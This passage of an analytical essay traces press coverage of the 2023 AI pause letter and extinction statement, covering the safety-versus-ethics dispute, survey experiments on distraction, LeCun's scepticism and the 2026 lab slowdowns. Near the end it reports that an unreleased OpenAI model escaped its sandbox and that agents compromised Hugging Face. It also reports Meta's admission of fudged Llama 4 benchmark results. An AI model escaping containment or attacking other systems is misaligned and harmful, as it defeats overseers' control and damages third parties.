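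To bring the sides closer, Thornhill quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Tasioulas regrets that the camps seem to be "engaged in internecine warfare" and suggests that they are mostly arguing about different things. The safety camp sees the technology as the problem and wants a technical fix, while the ethics camp looks at the society and economy around it.

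Thornhill proposes a separate policy for each side. He wants existing regulators to enforce the laws on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and those laws to be updated where necessary. For the longer term, he backs Hogarth's international body, which he calls "a smart idea" but thinks would be hard to create quickly. He calls it "madness" to trust profit-driven companies alone with the possibility of AGI, "however remote". This argument doesn't require him to take a side on when AGI will come, since even a small chance of it would justify oversight.

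Tasioulas's diagnosis is helpful but incomplete. The two camps want compatible things to the extent that a government can both enforce privacy law and fund an AGI laboratory. But the ethics researchers also object to the talk of apocalypse itself, and giving each camp its own policy does not address that objection. They think such talk makes companies' products seem more powerful than they are and draws attention away from people already being harmed.

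### Why do they keep building it?

In June, after the extinction statement, Shrimsley asked in *Don't blame us for AI's threat to humanity, we're just the technologists* why people who feared a technology did not stop making it. He was also responding to Matt Clifford, who was setting up the British prime minister's AI taskforce and had said that models might "kill many humans, not all humans" within about two years. Shrimsley compared the signatories unfavourably with inventors in English potting sheds, most of whom can work out for themselves that a machine that might burn down the house is a bad idea. He suggested, ironically, that these inventors should have raised several billion pounds first and then written to the council asking it to control them.

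He mocks the signatories' defence that they would love to do more, "but, you see", Google cannot let itself be beaten by Microsoft. So they have warned the politicians, whose record on threats of extinction does not reassure him. In the last scene, as the machines take over, the AI asks its makers why they carried on, and they answer, "What do you mean? We signed a statement."

Shrimsley mocks the executives but does not reveal whether he shares their fear of extinction. In a more serious passage, he says the advances cannot be uninvented. He also sees a case for slowing down while chatbots invent facts for reasons their makers do not fully understand.

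The defence he mocks is stronger than he allows. Because a lab would lose so much by stopping alone, its head can sincerely want a rule for everyone while continuing to compete. This explains why a company stays in a race, but it is less convincing as a reason for entering one. Hogarth wrote that DeepMind "fired the starting gun" and that OpenAI's founders set it up to compete. A lab head who wants binding rules could also propose some. The satire's last line works because the statement contained none.

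Others doubted that the executives were sincere. The Irish Times' own business columnist observed in *Forget Skynet, AI is more likely to terminate low-pay jobs* (2023) that many of those predicting disaster were "heavily invested in the technology’s success", and that vague warnings shifted responsibility to politicians. This charge of advertising is hard to reconcile with Shrimsley's charge of recklessness, which assumes that the executives believe their warning. Neither criticism applies to signatories without a product to sell. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from a technology come from the people who control it, an argument that does not depend on whether the executives were sincere.

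### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The most common complaint about both appeals was that they drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. Nature's editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. Hogarth and Thornhill both answered that governments should deal with present and future risks together, but neither offered evidence that the public would attend to both.

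Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) separates two questions that the complaint combines. One is whether existential risk is real. If it is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker put it, then money spent on it is wasted even if nobody else gets less as a result. Häggström, a mathematician who says he sympathizes mostly with the safety side, thinks the risk is real but accepts that nobody has proved it.

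The warnings about AI safety would take attention away from AI ethics if the total attention to AI's effects on society were fixed, but they might also increase that total, with enough of the increase going to ethics to leave it better off. Häggström cites two early studies that suggest the second possibility. Erich Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources after the spring of 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially, though ChatGPT's popularity and many other factors could have contributed. In an experiment by D. Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for addressing ethics problems.

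The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant saw five headlines with opening lines, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

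The table gives the change in average ratings among people who saw the existential headlines, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
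| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. In June, people in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

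The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They test what the critics feared less directly, because survey questions about bias remind people of it, while a front page filled with stories about extinction may not. Hoes and Gilardi also did not measure how editors divide their space, or how funders and legislators divide money and time. Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

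Apart from the question of distraction, extinction may be a poor subject for rousing the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

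## How did the dispute run on in the FT's later coverage?

On 15 June 2023 the FT published an interview in which an industry figure, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, complained that talk of extinction distracts from real problems. Gomez, a former Google researcher, called debates about an AGI takeover "an absurd use of our time". *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he was attacking the pause letter itself. He objected that the institute had written about a superintelligent system taking over, which he thought exceptionally improbable.

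Gomez wanted people to worry about bot farms instead. He said that anyone could now flood social media with accounts that looked human, and that readers who kept seeing the same idea, apparently from everyone, would come to share it "because we're herd animals". He wanted social networks to verify that their users were people, and gave Musk some credit for attempting this at Twitter. He also opposed letting chatbots give medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

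He was closer to the letter than his tone suggests, since the institute had also worried about propaganda and called for watermarks. His priorities also suited his company. Cohere built models for businesses to train on their own data, so fake accounts and careless medical advice were mostly problems for makers of public chatbots, such as OpenAI. In the passages Mollman quotes, Gomez does not mention exploited workers or the power of a few large companies, which were among the ethics camp's main concerns.

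### From guest essay to government

On 18 June, about nine weeks after the FT published his essay on slowing the race to AGI, Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which developers build other products. The taskforce had an initial £100 million, and Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023). The taskforce was very different from the Island he had imagined in his essay. He was to advance safety research before the summit Britain would host later that year, according to Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth to head UK's AI taskforce* (2023).

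Hogarth had told FT readers that he owned shares in Anthropic and meant to keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety. He could do neither as chair of the taskforce, and the UK government (2023) announced that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or safety tools for them. Selling his stakes in the safety-tool companies mattered because they would have gained customers if the taskforce recommended more safety testing.

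UKTN quoted the extinction statement as background to Hogarth's appointment, which is some evidence that journalists saw the two as connected. But ministers could have chosen Hogarth, an experienced investor in AI, without reading either the statement or his essay. Gomez's criticism is clearly linked to the appeals, because he named the letter.

### LeCun's case against the fear of extinction

In August 2023 the Financial Times published *The sceptical case on generative AI*. Doubt about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, is different from doubt about existential risk. An investor may think ChatGPT will never earn back its costs and still fear what a later system could do. Yann LeCun of Meta doubted both the technology and the danger, and explained why in an FT interview that October, shortly before the British summit at Bletchley Park.

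The FT headlined its interview with LeCun *AI will never threaten humans, says top AI scientist*. LeCun called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous" and said that machines smarter than people would remain under human control. But he also called the debate on existential risk "very premature", which is a weaker claim than the headline's "never". Today in the Markets reposted the interview, and its text may differ from the FT's final version, though Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) quotes several of the same passages word for word.

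#### Intelligence and domination

LeCun told the Financial Times that science fiction had taught people to expect intelligent machines to seize control. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he said, adding that if the cleverest people wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

This argument doesn't depend on the models of 2023. It works well against the plot of *The Terminator*, but less well against the danger Hogarth had described in the FT. The AGI in Russell's example uses up oxygen while making the oceans less acidic and has no wish to rule anybody, so Einstein's career doesn't help us judge it.

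LeCun responded to the concern about badly designed goals by saying that developers could encode "moral character" into advanced systems, much as people pass laws to govern human behaviour. This assumed a solution to the problem that worried alignment researchers, which was that nobody knew how to do this reliably or how to check afterwards that it had worked.

#### What the models could not do

LeCun said the models of the day were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of real reasoning". He pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and no AI system could, and said nobody had a design for a system that could learn even as well as a cat. He thought OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been "consistently over-optimistic" and still needed several conceptual breakthroughs to reach human-level intelligence.

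This part of his case did depend on the models of 2023, and the claim about planning and reasoning is now out of date. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026, made large gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) reported that the company was getting 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, and it would be of little use for this if it could not plan.

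The comparisons with the teenager and the cat have held up better because they are about how quickly a system learns. A model can do a day's professional work and still have needed far more examples than any person to learn it. LeCun has also moved from describing what the models could do, as he did in 2023, to forecasting where they will stop. In 2026 he accepted that language models were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but insisted that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. What the models have achieved so far can't settle that forecast.

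#### Who gains from regulation

LeCun's remaining argument was that regulating research too early would entrench the big technology companies. He said those asking for it wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture means that companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. He blamed a "superiority complex" among leading firms that thought only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported this charge near the top.

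Regulation can favour large companies. They can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can, and a developer who gives a model away cannot supervise everyone who downloads it. But Meta had built its strategy on releasing its models openly, so its chief scientist, like Gomez, had a stake in the outcome. A rule's effect also depends on how it is written. A pause with a high enough computing threshold would have bound only the largest companies.

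LeCun kept to this view as the technology changed. When Anthropic reported an AI-driven cyberattack that needed almost no human oversight, he accused the company of using questionable studies to get rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In January 2026, the CFA Institute quoted him as saying "Do not regulate research and development". He did want regulation where AI is deployed in ways that may greatly affect people's rights, which is close to what the ethics camp had asked for in 2023.

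He also told the FT that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before the jet was invented. Gizmodo also reported the comparison. Jet airlines did face strict rules once they existed, so the comparison supports delaying regulation of AI research rather than never regulating it.

The FT gave LeCun's opponents more room than it had given Hinton's opponents in its May profile. In the reposted text, the FT notes that critics feared open models would help people spread disinformation or make biological weapons, and that Hinton and Bengio had warned of existential risk. It also says that both men had called for a slowdown, though in the spring Hinton had doubted that a pause would work. The text names neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. The interview was tied to the summit and a forthcoming FT podcast. Business Insider, not the FT, set LeCun's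 remarks beside the extinction statement.

### Doomers and utopians

The Financial Times' *Superintelligent AI*, a five-part season of its Tech Tonic podcast, ran in November and December 2023. FT technology journalist Madhumita Murgia presented it with John Thornhill. In the first episode, they asked how close human-level AI was and whether a superintelligent system would pose an existential risk. They spoke to Bengio, "who is concerned", and LeCun, "who isn't", as the FT's description put it. Listeners heard two winners of the same Turing Award disagree about the science, which no FT news report on the two appeals had included.

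Their third guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Thornhill had accused of "hyperventilating" in April. The FT's title for the episode, "The Doomers", used LeCun's mocking word and grouped Bengio with the much more radical Yudkowsky.

The FT's suggestions for further reading gave a fair spread of opinion, including Hogarth's essay, the August article on the sceptical case and the interview with LeCun. The FT listed only the titles, so listeners could not learn from the list that Hogarth, who was urging a slowdown, now chaired a government taskforce.

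In the second episode, "The Utopians", the Financial Times asked why AI companies were building these machines if even they were worried about an existential threat. Shrimsley had turned the same question into a joke in June. The guests included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the organisation that published it. LeCun appeared again, as did Emily Bender. She had dismissed the pause letter as hype, so she could challenge the question's assumption that the companies' fears should be taken at face value.

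The fourth episode was about the beliefs behind the pursuit of superintelligence. Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the Extropians, a group of futurists who exchanged ideas on a mailing list in the early 1990s. Connor Leahy, who had signed the pause letter, and Timnit Gebru, who had publicly rejected it, then told the Financial Times why the group's continuing influence worried them. Both objected to the ambitions of the people building AI, though most coverage in 2023 put people like them on opposite sides. The last episode, "Conscious Machines", was about machine consciousness.

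The FT's descriptions of the first, second and fourth episodes mention neither appeal, although many of the guests had written, signed or attacked one of them. The further reading for the fourth episode includes an FT story from that March about companies cutting their AI ethics staff, but not the FT's report on the letter.

### The race becomes the story

The FT continued to cover LeCun regularly. Smith (2025), in Fortune, credited it with reporting in November 2025 that he planned to leave Meta and found a start-up. The FT's Melissa Heikkilä then interviewed him over a meal in Paris for *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. He told her that he had once read the linguist Noam Chomsky and thought Chomsky must be wrong, because "Intelligence really is about learning". Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* reproduces the passage. That belief helps to explain why he had compared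 AI's ability to learn with a cat's and gave little weight to its exam results.

He also admitted that Meta's team had misled the public about Llama 4, its 2025 language model, by using different versions of the model for different tests. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, according to The Decoder. The admission, from a man who had spent years warning against regulation, supported Thornhill's 2023 argument that outsiders should audit the companies.

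In 2026 Tech Tonic returned to the leading companies in a five-part season called "AI Labs", presented by Murad Ahmed. In the 2023 series, Murgia and Thornhill had asked whether superintelligent AI might threaten humanity. The Financial Times gave Ahmed's main question as "Who will come out on top?" His episodes covered Google DeepMind's attempt at a comeback, Sam Altman's leadership of OpenAI, Elon Musk's plans for AI in space and Mark Zuckerberg's spending at Meta. All the guests named in the episode descriptions are FT journalists, whereas the 2023 guests included scientists and critics.

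Ahmed began with an episode titled "Are Anthropic really the good guys?" He discussed it with Thornhill and with Cristina Criddle, who had reported on the extinction statement for the FT. Anthropic presents itself as more safety-conscious than OpenAI, but its sales to businesses were booming and it was releasing increasingly powerful models. The FT's description of the episode adds that the latest was "claimed to be so dangerous it can't be released to the public". This repeats, about a single company, the 2023 suspicion that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Holding back a model costs sales, so it is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement, although a company can also profit from looking responsible.

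The chief executives of three of the five companies in the series had signed the extinction statement, and Musk, who ran a fourth, had signed the pause letter. The FT's descriptions of the series do not mention this, though the presenters may have brought up 2023 on air. The articles the FT recommends are all about later events.

### The labs ask for a slowdown

In 2026 AI companies revived the idea of a pause. The events of that summer and autumn tested what Gomez and LeCun had told the FT. In June Anthropic warned that AI could soon build itself without human involvement and urged a global pause (Nolan, 2026). This warning was close to the "intelligence explosion" with which Thornhill had opened his second column.

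Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. Axios reported that the company's agents had escaped and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. The escape can be explained without supposing that the agents wanted to dominate anyone, so LeCun's point about Einstein still holds, but his confidence that such machines "will be under our control" looks less justified. The escape also counts against his advice to regulate deployment and leave research alone, because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

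Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A week later, Altman and Musk both backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a global slowdown, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless' AI development* (2026). Of the two, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

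Later in September, OpenAI paused training of more powerful models after another incident. The German report *OpenAI pausiert Training neuer KI-Modelle nach weiterem Vorfall* (2026) described this as pulling the emergency brake.

These pauses followed OpenAI's own accidents, and nothing connects them directly to the 2023 letter. They also involved only one company, whereas the institute had wanted every major lab to stop. Tegmark had said that no company could pause alone, but OpenAI twice paused at least part of its work on its own. Gomez's objection that an industry-wide pause was "not plausibly implementable" is still untested, since the companies have asked for a general slowdown but have not yet carried one out.
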